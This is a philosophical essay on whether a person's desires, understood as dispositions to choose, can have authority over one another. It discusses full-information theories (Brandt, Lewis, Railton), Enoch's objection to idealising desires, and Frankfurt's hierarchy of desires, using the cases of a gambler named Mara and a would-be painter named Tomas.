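# Idealised preferences, dispositions to choose, and the authority of some desires over others

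## Desires as dispositions to choose, and the problem of authority

A desire is a state of mind that tends to affect what a person does, feels and thinks. Someone who wants tea will usually make herself a cup, and until she does, she will probably feel some urge to and keep thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects make up the desire and which only accompany it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that wanting tea consists in being disposed to get tea, and the feelings and thoughts are side effects. Theories of this kind, called dispositional accounts, identify having a desire with having certain dispositions, above all dispositions to choose.

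People often choose badly, through ignorance, haste or habit. Philosophers who want to ground a person's values in her desires therefore tend to ask what she would be disposed to choose under better conditions, such as full information and calm reflection, rather than what she is disposed to choose now. These improved dispositions are her idealised preferences. An idealisation procedure turns the actual chooser into the improved one through more facts, thought and experience. The theories that Smith, Lewis and Johnston debated in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) similarly analyse value as a disposition to take a favourable attitude to something under suitable conditions.

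Some desires seem to discredit others, which is different from outweighing them. A woman who wants to be rid of her urge to gamble thinks the urge should not count, or should count for less, rather than being one more want to trade off against the rest. Yet she could have lacked either desire. If both are only dispositions to choose, why should one disqualify the other?

### The dispositional account

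A disposition to choose is a standing tendency to pick one option over another in given circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise. A person can be disposed to choose tea over coffee in a week when nobody offers her either, just as a wine glass is fragile while it sits safely in a cupboard. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, thinks of dispositions as generalisations about what would happen across a range of normal conditions. A professor who is disposed to interpret her colleagues' remarks charitably keeps the disposition while she is asleep or in a foul mood. A disposition is therefore close to a fact about what someone would do if such-and-such happened, but Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, cautions that the two are probably not identical. For example, the professor would not take a colleague's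 remark kindly while in her foul mood, but she is still disposed to be charitable.

A preference is comparative, in that a person prefers tea to coffee if she is disposed to choose tea when she can have either but not both. Preferences can be derived from desires of different strengths. Decision theorists usually do the reverse, taking pairwise preferences as basic and deriving from a large enough set of them how strongly a rational person wants each thing. The philosopher John Pollock objected that a brain would need at least a billion billion pairwise preferences to encode what some three hundred facts about desires could generate. The problem of authority arises whichever side is right, since a ranking of options by preference contains no more information about authority than a list of desires with their strengths.

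The simplest dispositional account equates wanting something with being disposed to act so as to bring it about. That leaves out the agent's beliefs, which often explain why what she does differs from what she wants. Robert Stalnaker includes them in his definition from *Inquiry* (1984), which Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) quotes. On this definition, someone desires a thing if she is disposed to do what would tend to produce it if all her beliefs were true. Suppose a thirsty man reaches for a bottle of bleach that he takes for water. Drinking it would poison him, but it would quench his thirst if his beliefs were true, so he wants to quench his thirst.

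Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, gave beliefs a larger role. He held that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. This rules out mere tics. A woman with a stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter, and would be even if all her beliefs were true, but she is not disposed to do whatever she thinks would make her stutter. Smith also distinguished desires from beliefs. When someone sees a door standing open, her belief that it is shut tends to disappear, whereas her desire that it be shut tends to persist and lead her to close it. Holton describes a desire, on this view, as a bundle of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs. These dispositions need not feel like anything, which seems right for many ordinary desires. A person crossing the road to buy groceries wants to get to the other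 side but may feel no longing.

Counterexamples remain. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and this belief disposes him to serve that way, but he does not want to double fault. Conversely, people seem able to wish that they had never been born, or that pi were a rational number, though no action could bring either about. Defenders can reply that these are wishes, not desires proper, and a theory of choice loses little by excluding them. The most awkward case is a man who turns on every radio within reach. In the version that Atheist Ethicist takes from the philosopher Graham Oddie, a demon has planted a chip in his brain that makes him do it whenever he believes he can. Holton tells the story without the demon and adds that the man gets no pleasure or satisfaction from turning them on. The man meets both Stalnaker's condition and Smith's,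 yet it sounds wrong to say that he wants the radios on.

A broader form of the account deals with the radio man by adding more dispositions. Schwitzgebel's *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024) treats a desire as a profile of behavioural, felt and cognitive dispositions. A father who wants his daughter to do well at school is disposed to encourage her and leave her homework in peace, to feel glad when she succeeds and anxious when she slacks, and to make plans around her education and reject aims that conflict with it. Nobody matches such a profile perfectly, but he has the desire if he matches it closely enough, just as someone is an extravert if they have enough of the typical dispositions. The radio man has one part of the profile and almost nothing else, so he has no desire, or barely has one. Schwitzgebel treats valuing as an overlapping profile that lasts longer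 than most desires and is more closely tied to what a person endorses on reflection, but is not different in kind.

### What the account explains

The problem of authority deserves attention because the dispositional account of desire has considerable strengths. It explains how a student can go on wanting to graduate while she sleeps. It allows animals to have desires without judging anything good, so a rat can want to get away from a cat. It also fits the way economists infer an agent's preferences from her actions.

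The link between desire and disposition also makes choices evidence of exactly what someone wants. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, describe Millie, who is eating a chocolate chip cookie and says she wants some milk. The only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, and she is not disposed to drink it, though nothing stops her. Grant and Phillips-Brown conclude that she does want to drink milk, as she says, but has no desire that just any milk would satisfy. Her dispositions show what she wants more precisely than her words do. The argument requires only that people are disposed to satisfy their desires, not that desires are themselves dispositions.

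A dispositional account can also accommodate conflicting desires, with some care. Ashwell (2009) complains in *Desires and Dispositions* that theorists of desire have overlooked the possibility of conflicting behavioural dispositions. A dieter facing chocolate cake is disposed both to reach for it and to turn away, and she cannot do both. The natural remedy is to say that each disposition shows itself only when other things are equal, and that the presence of the other disposition means they are not. But Milligan points out in *Whimsical Desires* that if the triggering conditions are broad enough, it becomes trivially true that anyone with a desire has a disposition, because she would bring about what she desires if she could and nothing else mattered. A useful dispositional account therefore has to specify the circumstances in which the disposition would show itself.

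Some critics reject the dispositional approach altogether. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue, mainly about belief, that stored mental representations explain psychological findings that dispositions do not. They may be right, but the problem of authority would remain. If Mara, who appears below, had both "bet tonight" and "stop wanting to bet" stored as mental representations, we would still have to ask why the second should count for more.

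### Outweighed, mistaken, discredited

A person can have a desire and be right not to act on it for several reasons. The most common is that another desire outweighs it. For example, a woman who wants to stay in bed gets up because her desire to catch the early train is stronger. On the usual definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one desire is stronger than another if the agent is disposed to act on it when all else is equal and she believes that a separate action would satisfy each desire but that she cannot satisfy both. Her desire to stay in bed still counts even though it is outweighed, and if the train is cancelled, she has no reason not to go back to sleep.

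A desire may instead rest on a false belief. The man with the bleach wants to drink from the bottle only because he thinks it holds water. If he learned what was in it, he would no longer want to drink it, but he would still be thirsty. Stalnaker's and Smith's definitions handle this case well because they distinguish the man's goal from his mistaken means of achieving it.

One desire discredits another when it removes or reduces the other's claim to be satisfied. The discredited desire can be the stronger of the two, and the agent can know everything relevant about its object. It does not regain its full claim even when acting on it would not interfere with anything else she wants, unlike the wish to stay in bed, which regains its full claim when there is no train to catch.

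Suppose Mara bets online most evenings, knowing the odds and what she has lost. She wants to be rid of the urge, and one morning she installs a blocker on her phone. Her desire to be rid of the urge is a second-order desire, a desire about one of her own desires. It seems to have authority, meaning that it determines what she should pursue. When the blocker works, we would naturally say that Mara got what she wanted, although on most evenings she would have chosen to bet.

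Tomas longs to paint, but he grew up in a harsh household that had no patience with such things, and as a result he wishes the longing would go away. His wish has the same form as Mara's, and he too has tried to make it prevail, by giving away his brushes. Yet it does not seem to have authority over the longing. If he lost the longing, a friend who knew his history would more likely be sorry than congratulate him.

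### Why strength is not authority

The distinction between strength and authority is old. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century English bishop, compared human nature with a civil constitution in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*. In a constitution, the members are subordinated in various ways under one supreme authority, regardless of how strong each one is. A mob can overpower a magistrate without acquiring the right to give orders. Butler placed the supreme authority in conscience, but one can accept his distinction without accepting that conscience has this authority.

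Authority might still be a subtler kind of strength, since strength is less simple than the usual definition suggests. Burdman (2025), in *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, argues that a desire can be strong in how intensely it feels, how highly the agent values its object, how much it moves her, how long it persists and how often it recurs, and that none of these is the real measure of strength. In addiction, the test case, people can usually resist any single craving, so it is an open question whether cravings are exceptionally strong at moving them. But the cravings are exceptional in how often they return and how long they persist despite the harm they do.

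This makes it harder to find authority among the dimensions of strength. Persistence, recurrence and the number of choices a desire controls would all wrongly favour Mara's urge. According to Moral Apologetics' *Summary of Chapter 5 of John Hare's The Moral Gap*, the philosopher John Hare thinks that adding up the decisions a desire controls measures its power more than its authority, and that a desire is central to a person only if she finds its object important to her life as a whole. That test may be right for Mara, but Tomas, taught to believe that a serious man does not paint, may find it important to his life as a whole that his longing to paint should go. Valuing in general faces the same problem if it is one more disposition.

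The conditions that trigger a desire don't explain its authority either. Mara feels her urge in the evening, with the phone in her hand, and in the morning she wishes to be rid of it. Tomas might feel his longing in a gallery, and the next day at his desk wish to be rid of it. A dispositional account can record these patterns accurately, but they don't show that morning desires have authority over evening ones. If morning desires did have that authority, Tomas's wish to be rid of his longing would have it too.

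The broader form of the account looks more promising, since it can include Mara's regret after a night of betting and her relief when the blocker works. But it can also include Tomas's shame after an afternoon with borrowed paints and his relief when a month goes by without the longing. We can stipulate that the two cases match at every point.

The wishes plainly differ in where they came from. Tomas's came from a harsh upbringing, which seems to count against it. But upbringing produces nearly everyone's desires, and Mara's dislike of gambling may come from having strict parents. Anyone who says that Tomas's upbringing distorted his desires while Mara's taught her something is already taking a view about which desires should count.

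A more deflating explanation of the contrast is that people tend to think badly of gambling and well of painting, and may only be reporting that. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog argues along these lines about judgements of a person's "true self". On this view, we set a desire aside because it has some quality that happens to be common among desires people reject, not because the agent wishes she lacked it. Very often we simply think the behaviour is bad. This is a serious rival explanation, and it means that the two cases cannot by themselves prove that authority is a feature of anyone's desires. It is also a problem for defenders of the dispositional account who hoped to define what is good for Mara by her desires, because they would first have to know which of her desires to use.

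### Four claims that cannot all be true

The problem comes down to four claims, each with something to be said for it:

1. Desires are only dispositions to choose.
2. Dispositions to choose differ from one another only in strength, trigger and object.
3. Some desires have an authority over others that is not a matter of strength, trigger or object.
4. The desires that have this authority are contingent: the agent could have lacked them without being irrational.

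If the first claim also included dispositions to feel and think, the second would list more differences, but the difficulty would be the same, as the stipulated match between Mara and Tomas shows.

Strictly, the first three claims are enough to produce the contradiction. If desires are nothing but dispositions, and dispositions have no further respect in which to differ, then no desire can have authority. The claim about contingency rules out an easy reply, which is that authority is not a feature of the desire itself, and that a desire has it when reason requires every agent to have that desire. Reason does not seem to require Mara's wish of everyone. Someone with money to spare who contentedly bets every evening need not be making any mistake in reasoning, and a person who never cared about painting is not irrational either.

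Five answers are available, and each gives up or rereads something different:

- Full-information theorists reread authority as a matter of trigger: the desires that count are those the agent would have if she knew the relevant facts.
- Harry Frankfurt's view, on which free will depends on what Scanlon calls the relation between first-order desires and "higher-order volitions", suggests rereading authority as a matter of object: the desires that count are those about which desires should move one.
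- Philosophers who appeal to judgement or reason deny that dispositions to choose are all there is to go on, and some of them deny that the authoritative desires are contingent.
- Those who look to the agent's own outlook accept contingency and deny that dispositions differ only in strength, trigger and object, because a desire can also have a special place in the outlook from which she deliberates.
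- Sceptics deny that any desire has authority of this kind, and explain the difference between Mara and Tomas by the strength of their desires, by what the desires are for, or by the tastes of whoever is judging them.

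## The view that authority belongs to what an informed agent would want

People sometimes get what they wanted and find that it does them no good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Ignorance can also keep people from wanting things that would be good for them. A man who would love pineapple, for example, may have no wish to try it. Full-information theorists generalise from such cases and hold that the desires with authority are those an agent would have if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly about them.

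Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how counterexamples make the theory more elaborate. Suppose the theorist starts with the view that a thing is good for someone if and only if she desires it. A counterexample is a person who wants a strong drug because she doesn't know its long-term effects, so the theorist adds the condition that she has information about the drug. But she might have the information and fail to understand it, so he adds the capacity to understand. Facts about two films won't tell her how each would affect her, so he adds experience of the alternatives. Finally, he adds instrumental rationality, competence at choosing means to one's ends.

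All these additions concern the conditions under which the agent chooses. Much of the view's appeal is that a dispositional account has to specify such conditions anyway. If the view works, some desires have authority over others even though desires are only dispositions to choose, and the theorist only has to add which circumstances matter.

### Brandt's test

Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, gave a psychological version of the view in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational, whatever its object, if it would survive, or arise from, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy, and irrational if it would fade under that process. The person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind the relevant available facts at the moments when they bear on what she wants. Brandt ruled out praise, blame, rewards and appeals to anyone's prestige so that nobody's values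 could influence the outcome.

Brandt expected the treatment to work because he thought people acquire many desires and aversions by association, often from unrepresentative experiences. A man who was bitten once by a dog as a boy may still avoid all dogs, and reminding himself often and vividly that most dogs are harmless may weaken the aversion. In the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, the philosopher Adrian Piper describes the treatment as an attempt to modify idiosyncratic childhood associations, partly by training people to tell apart things they have learned to lump together.

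Piper objects that Brandt's test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. The objection has force because a fact can cause a desire to fade without being a reason to give it up. Allan Gibbard used examples of this kind against Brandt. Someone who vividly pictured his fellow diners' digestive tracts at every meal might lose all desire for dinner parties, but there was nothing wrong with the desire. Conversely, an obsession that no fact can weaken easily passes Brandt's test, so the more deeply conditioned a desire is, the more likely it is to count as rational.

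To keep the test realistic, Brandt said that a desire is irrational "only to the extent that repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it". Piper replies, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, that the word "would" still makes this a claim about what is counterfactually conceivable. Someone who identifies desires with dispositions has little reason to object to that, since dispositions are close to facts about what would happen. They should worry more that a desire's resistance to exposure looks like one more kind of strength.

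### Lewis's definition, clause by clause

David Lewis gave a more compact version in his paper *Dispositional Theories of Value*. He proposed that a thing in the appropriate category counts as a value exactly when ideal conditions would dispose us to value it. He then had to explain what valuing is, what can be valued, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily.

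Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it. He considered a thoughtful addict who desires his high but hates himself for it and wants to be rid of the desire. The addict does not desire an ordinary, sober state of mind, but he wishes he did. Lewis concluded that the addict values sobriety, not the high. The appropriate category of things to value includes anything a person can desire, including conditions of herself such as being calm or well liked.

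The ideal conditions are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. If a man praises a life free of all ties to other people but has very little idea of what it would be like, his praise is poor evidence that such a life is a value. To find out, he should imagine the life as thoroughly and vividly as he can and see whether he wants to want it. As Sobel observes, Lewis requires the agent to have accurate powers of imagination but not to know every truth.

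By "we" Lewis meant, roughly, the speaker and people like her, so people with different dispositions may have different values. But Michael Smith held that all fully rational agents would have to converge. When we ask which of Mara's desires have authority for her, we can take "we" to mean Mara alone.

Lewis offered the equivalence as an analysis of what "value" means. It seems to follow that if we had been disposed to value cruelty, cruelty would have been a value. Lewis denied that this quite follows, but admitted that his theory "comes too close for comfort". One can block the inference by tying the word "we" to people as they actually are, so that cruelty would still not have been a value even if we had been different. Lewis thought this only made the worry harder to state, because we might still have had other dispositions and used the word "value" just as we do. He therefore reluctantly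 accepted that authoritative desires are contingent.

His definition handles the addict well, mainly because of its clause about valuing. The clause about imagination contributes very little, since the addict already knows exactly what the high is like. His wish not to have the desire counts against it, and he would have that wish with or without a vivid imagination.

### Railton's adviser

Peter Railton noticed that becoming fully informed can change a person so much that his new desires are no guide to what would be good for his old self. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) starts with an ordinary person, A, and imagines a version of him, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and flawless instrumental rationality. On Railton's account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were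 in A's actual circumstances.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the informed version of Lonnie, knows this and knows how unappealing Lonnie finds clear liquids. He would still want Lonnie to want them, or at least to act as if he did.

Railton could not define Lonnie's good as what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because Lonnie-Plus is no longer in Lonnie's position. Someone who knows everything does not want more information, but an ignorant person may badly need it. If we defined a person's good this way, no one would benefit from learning anything. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy, which is explaining a fact about someone by what would be true in circumstances that would remove that fact. Railton designed his account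 to avoid it, as the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) notes.

Michael Smith used an example of Gary Watson's to make the same point about reasons. A squash player has just lost badly and is so angry that he would probably hit his opponent with the racket if he walked over to shake hands. A calm and rational version of the player would walk over and shake hands. But the actual player has good reason to leave the court, and his calm self would advise him to. His anger is part of what gives him this reason, and idealisation removes the anger.

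Shemmer asks what standards the informed adviser is supposed to use. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, we learn what suits John, not what is good for the neighbour. An informed self could likewise want leisure for himself and toil for his actual self, and we would conclude that he was perverse, not that toil was good for his actual self. The natural solution, requiring the adviser to be benevolent, makes the theory circular, because being benevolent towards someone means aiming at her good, which the theory was meant to define.

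Shemmer also imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. The informed self now wants his actual self to convert, but his actual self thinks this unreasonable. Shemmer therefore requires that the informed self's advice be justifiable, at least in principle, to someone the actual person could reasonably trust. This requirement seems right, but it relies on a standard of justification that does not come from the informed self's dispositions to choose. Without such a standard, the informed self's contingent attitude to the person he used to be determines which of that person's desires have authority.

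### What more information can discredit

The easiest case is Bernard Williams's example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. Sobel treats this as purely a mistake about means, like the mistake of the man who took bleach for water. Every theory of desire handles such cases, and no desire in them discredits another.

The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart may be different, since she may want the marriage for its own sake. If so, her mistake is about the end itself. She wants a marriage that is not available, and her desire may disappear entirely once she sees the available one clearly. A full-information theorist can reasonably say that the desire had no claim to satisfaction, however strong it was.

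A desire's origin can discredit it in a similar way. Suppose a medical student finds out that she first wanted to be a surgeon at seven, to impress a father who never cared what she did. If she then loses the ambition, the full-information theorist will say that it lacked authority, but if she keeps it, its origin does not matter.

This lets Brandt compare Tomas's wish to lose his longing to paint with Mara's wish to lose her urge to bet, without first deciding whose upbringing was a distortion. He can expose both wishes to the facts, including facts about their origins, and see whether they persist. Tomas's wish might fade once he vividly took in that his family scorned painting only because they scorned anything that did not pay, and that painters' lives do not generally go badly. Mara's bank statements, by contrast, would sustain her wish. This would be a principled way to distinguish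 the two wishes, provided they did respond like this.

Railton does not expect a person to lose a desire just because her informed self would not support it. He thinks that if she became genuinely and vividly convinced of this, she would presumably feel that it counted against acting on the desire. He concedes that perhaps neither reason nor logic requires this adjustment, and that it might be "merely psychological". Still, this is close to the kind of discrediting that Mara's case requires, because the desire keeps its strength but loses some of its authority.

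Other desires survive full information although we might wish they did not. Railton admits that people might be made in such a way that some "not-very-appetizing things" are essential to their flourishing, and he would rather call such ends cruel or philistine than insist they could never be part of anyone's good. This follows from his theory, because requiring a desire to be informed constrains how it forms but not what it is for.

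### Mara with all the facts

Mara knows the odds and what she has lost, so a full-information theorist cannot dismiss her urge as a mistake about betting. The theorist can reply that there are two ways of knowing such things. Mara can recite her losses, but she does not picture them at nine in the evening with the phone in her hand. Brandt would have her picture them at that moment, and Lewis would have her imagine the whole evening through to the next morning. This reply is better than it first appears, because for some gamblers such imagining may be all that is missing.

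Suppose Mara goes through with it, every evening for several months, and the urge fades. The theorist can now say that the urge lacked authority, as most people would want. But her wish to be rid of the urge plays no part in that verdict, because Brandt's test depends only on how the urge responds to the facts. If she had been content to bet, the same exposure would have had the same effect, and her urge would have been just as irrational. Mara's case was puzzling because one of her desires seemed to count against another, and the test takes no account of that conflict.

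The urge might equally well persist. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, who study addiction, have argued since the 1990s that repeated drug use can make people want a drug more without making them like it more. If gambling can do the same, Mara could foresee a dull and expensive evening in perfect detail and still want to bet. Her wish to stop might fade instead. The relevant facts include how exciting the betting is, and perhaps that she can afford it better than she feared. If months of attention to these facts removed the wish, Brandt would have to call it irrational, but not the urge.

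Railton's adviser does better at first. Mara-Plus needs no blocker, since she can foresee exactly what she will do with a phone, but she can see that Mara needs one and want her to install it. A theory that asked what Mara-Plus wanted for herself would miss this. But suppose Mara-Plus puts herself in Mara's place and finds that both desires are still there: she would want to bet, and she would want not to want to. If we ask only what she would want Mara to want, only the second desire bears on the question. The urge to bet is then excluded because the question is about which desires to have, not because Mara-Plus is better informed. Railton also lets the adviser say what she would want Mara to *seek*, and the urge can bear on that question too.

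Tomas's case is worse for the view. If his wish to lose his longing survives full information, Tomas-Plus will tell him to give up painting, and with the same authority as Mara-Plus has when she tells Mara to give up betting. The theorist can predict that the wish would not survive. He may be right about most people like Tomas, but this is an empirical prediction, and the theory does not guarantee it. Or he can follow Railton and accept that losing the longing would be good for someone with that makeup. That is consistent, but it gives up the contrast between Tomas and Mara that the theory was supposed to explain.

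### Enoch's watch

David Enoch raised a more basic difficulty in *Why Idealize?* (2005). His targets include subjectivists, who hold that a person's desires make things good for her and do not merely indicate what is good. It makes sense to repair a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch reads, and a watch in good order is more likely to be right. But if the watch's reading *made* it a certain time, there would be no point in repairing it, since whatever it read would be correct. Enoch thinks subjectivists face the same problem when they appeal to what a person would want if she were better informed, because if her desires make things good for her, there is no point in correcting them.

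Enoch concludes that subjectivists face a dilemma. They can count all actual desires, which is clearly motivated but gives absurd results, or count only informed desires, which gives better results but needs a justification. The obvious justification is that informed people are better at detecting what is good independently of their desires, but a subjectivist cannot say that. Enoch also denies that it is enough for idealising to give the right answers, since one can always patch a theory until it does. Lewis had pointed out that when we doubt whether a thing is good, we try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that we do so because we assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact to find. He concedes that subjectivists who openly propose to *revise* the ordinary idea of value escape most of the objection, and Sobel notes that many prominent subjectivists have presented their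 theories in that spirit.

Railton can also reply that he never claimed the adviser's wants make anything good. He says that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of the facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation on which Lonnie-Plus would base his advice. Those facts explain the advice and not the other way round, just as the physics of a uranium sample explains why an ideally informed observer would assign a certain probability to its decay. On this reading, Railton is entitled to repair the watch. But countless facts are true of Lonnie, and we pick out the ones that bear on his good by asking which of them would move an informed Lonnie. This hardly matters for dehydration, but it matters a great deal for Mara, because the facts about her include both an urge and a wish to be rid of it, and we wanted to know which should carry weight.

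Sobel's simpler answer to Enoch is that information shows the agent what her options would really be like. For example, in a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the experimenters cleanse her palate between samples, keep her equally hungry throughout and vary the order of the flavours so that she tastes each one as it is. They do not need to know in advance which flavour she prefers, or to think that she ought to prefer one. The procedure has an independent fact to get right, as Enoch demands, but it is a fact about the ice cream and how it tastes to her, not about value. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, had the same idea when he tied a person's good to what she would desire with a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it.

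Sobel adds that a desire based on a false picture of its object is, in a sense, not for that object. The woman who wanted to marry her sweetheart wanted something that only resembled the marriage she would have had. A subjectivist who thinks that wanting a thing makes it good for someone therefore has good reason to check that the person wants that thing. This seems a good answer to Enoch's challenge. It explains why subjectivists idealise and why they do it by adding information, without presupposing any value that exists apart from desires. Enoch was not satisfied, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

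But Sobel's explanation of why misinformed desires lack authority does not help Mara, because her urge for an evening of betting remains when she pictures such an evening accurately. By Sobel's standard, the urge is as genuinely directed at its object as any desire could be, so the stronger his argument is, the more it supports the urge's authority.

Enoch and Sobel also disagree about what connects a person to her good. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on Brandt's theory distinguish two principles behind such accounts: how things go for someone depends substantially on what she desires, and it depends substantially on how well informed she is. The notes report Don Loeb's challenge that full-information theories can accommodate either principle but not both. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) illustrates the tension with David, a miserable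 traveller who does not know about a music festival near his apartment. If the festival is good for him because he already loves music, its value depends on his present state of mind more than Railton wanted. If it is good for him only because an idealised David would love music, the actual David may feel nothing there and wonder why he came.

Sobel has a fair reply to the second half of this. If someone would like butter pecan ice cream once she tasted it, it suits her, whether or not she wants any now. Few people feel threatened by the preferences they would have if they knew more, which is why travellers ask locals where to eat. Sobel argues that Enoch's alternative is what would alienate people. If every actual desire had authority, that would include "even the desires that she herself is alienated from".

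That remark describes Mara, and it also counts against Sobel's own theory. He is right that a theory connects an agent's good to her poorly if it gives full authority to a desire she rejects. But she can reject a perfectly well informed desire, and his theory gives authority to that desire too. Sobel mentions a different approach by Robert Noggle, who favours the desires a person more strongly identifies with. Enoch responded by asking why those desires should count and not the others. He seems to be right that any restriction on which desires have authority needs a justification, whether it is based on information or identification.

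Dale Dorsey thinks both sides have taken too narrow a view of what idealisation is for. In the abstract of a talk, he argues that idealisation can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory, and that subjectivism fundamentally requires idealised attitudes, though not idealised in the way most subjectivists think. His earlier paper *Subjectivism without Desire* (2012) proposes one alternative, that what is good for a person is what she would believe to be good for her if her beliefs on the matter were coherent and complete. This idealisation develops her own view of her good without adding information about the world.

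This is more promising for Mara, whose problem was never a lack of facts. But coherence alone does not determine whether she should lose the urge to bet or accept it, since either could make her coherent. Dorsey's proposal favours losing the urge only because it starts from what she believes is good for her rather than what she is disposed to choose. If Mara believes that she would be better off without betting, and this belief fits with the rest of what she thinks, her urge does not count. By the same reasoning, Tomas's urge to paint does not count if his family taught him thoroughly enough that painting is a waste of his life.

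## The view that authority comes from desires about desires

Mara's wish to be rid of her urge to bet is a desire about another desire. Full-information theories treat it like any other want, but in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory on the difference. He was trying to explain what makes someone a person with free will, but his answer also suggests that some desires have authority over others because the agent wants to act on them and not on competing desires.

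### Frankfurt's hierarchy

A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke or go for a run. People have many of these at once, and Frankfurt used "will" to mean the one that moves a person to act. A second-order desire is a desire about a first-order desire. Course notes from Pomona College describe his example of a doctor who wants to crave a drug so that he can know what his addicted patients feel, but who does not want to take it. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will. The doctor has no such volition about the craving, because he does not want it to move him to take the drug.

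Mara wants her urge to bet to go away, and while it lasts she wants it not to make her bet. Only the latter desire is what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. Her blocker can satisfy that volition and leave the urge as strong as ever, whereas a pill that removed the urge would satisfy both desires. Lewis defines valuing as desiring to desire, which does not distinguish between the two. Taken literally, his definition implies that the curious doctor values the drug.

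Frankfurt compared two addicts with similar cravings. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him, and it moves him anyway. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no second-order volitions. He may have conflicting desires and be clever about getting what he wants, but he has no preference about which desire moves him. Frankfurt thought that all non-human animals, young children and some adults are wantons. The unwilling addict can say that a force other than his own made him take the drug, but the wanton can't, because he never sided with either desire. The two men's first-order desires could match exactly in strength, so the strength of those desires isn't what distinguishes them.

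Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who is delighted with his craving and wants it to move him. Frankfurt held that this addict takes the drug of his own free will, although his will is not free, because the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. If second-order volitions confer authority, his craving has authority, but many people will hesitate to agree. Their hesitation is some evidence for the suggestion on The Experimental Philosophy Blog that such verdicts depend on what a desire is for.

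Frankfurt later applied the idea to authority in the lectures *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005). Some philosophers think that wanting something always gives a person at least a weak reason to pursue it. Frankfurt imagines that a desire to kill his beloved son suddenly comes over him, and that he recoils from it. He thinks it would be preposterous to say that he has a weak reason to shoot, which his stronger reasons override. In his view, a desire by itself gives a person only the problem of whether to identify with it. A person who identifies with the desire gives it some place among his priorities, however low, while a person who disowns it gives it none. A disowned desire may still overpower the person, but Frankfurt says that it then rules as a tyrant does and "has, for us, no legitimate authority."

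This is discrediting in the strict sense, and it fits Mara well. Even on an evening when a bet would cost her nothing, she need not think that the urge counts again. Frankfurt can also allow for someone who wants an urge to count for less but still to count for something, since she can accept it and rank it lower than its strength would suggest.

### Volitions as dispositions to choose

A second-order volition can be a disposition to choose. Mara is disposed to install a blocker, give her bank card to her sister, sign up to a register that bars her from betting sites and, if there were one, take a pill that dulled the urge. Each of these choices settles whether she will have a certain desire or whether she will act on it. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* similarly describes the willing addict as someone who would do whatever was necessary to regain his desire for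 the drug if a desire to abstain ever took over. Frankfurt extends the point to caring. Someone who cares about a goal is disposed to renew her desire for it when that desire starts to fade, whereas someone who idly wants to flick away a crumb would not mind losing the desire.

Mara's evenings complicate this view. At nine o'clock she may delete the blocker, which is also a choice about whether to act on her urge. Does she then have a second-order volition in favour of the urge? One way to find out would be to offer her, at that moment, a pill that would make the urge last another year. The willing addict would take it, but Mara probably would not, even with the betting site loading, because she is clearing an obstacle to a bet and has not changed her mind about the urge.

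A different pill would test whether she wants to bet at all. *Explaining Higher-Order Desires*, a blog post from 2008, suggests that an addict may really want relief from an unpleasant craving, which taking the drug or losing the addiction would provide equally well. If Mara were like that, she would be willing to take a pill that ended the urge at once instead of betting. If she turned it down and bet, we would conclude that she wanted to bet.

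So Frankfurt's theory is compatible with the view that desires are only dispositions to choose. A second-order volition differs from other dispositions in its object, a kind of difference already listed in the first section. But we still need a reason to think that having this object gives a disposition authority.

### One more desire

Gary Watson argued in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire gains no authority from being about other desires. Second-order volitions are themselves simply desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of contenders. An agent might not care which of her second-order desires won, and she would then be a wanton with respect to those. If she needs a third-order volition to care, we can ask the same question about that one, and so on without end.

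The problem is clearest when second-order desires conflict. Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, imagines someone who wishes he were more conservative and also wishes he were more radical. Frankfurt thought that a conflict of this kind, if severe enough, makes a person a helpless bystander to the forces that move him. Mara could easily have a milder conflict if she likes to think of herself as someone who takes risks and so partly wants to keep the urge. The hierarchy does not determine which of her second-order desires has authority, and if we pick the stronger one, we are again basing authority on strength.

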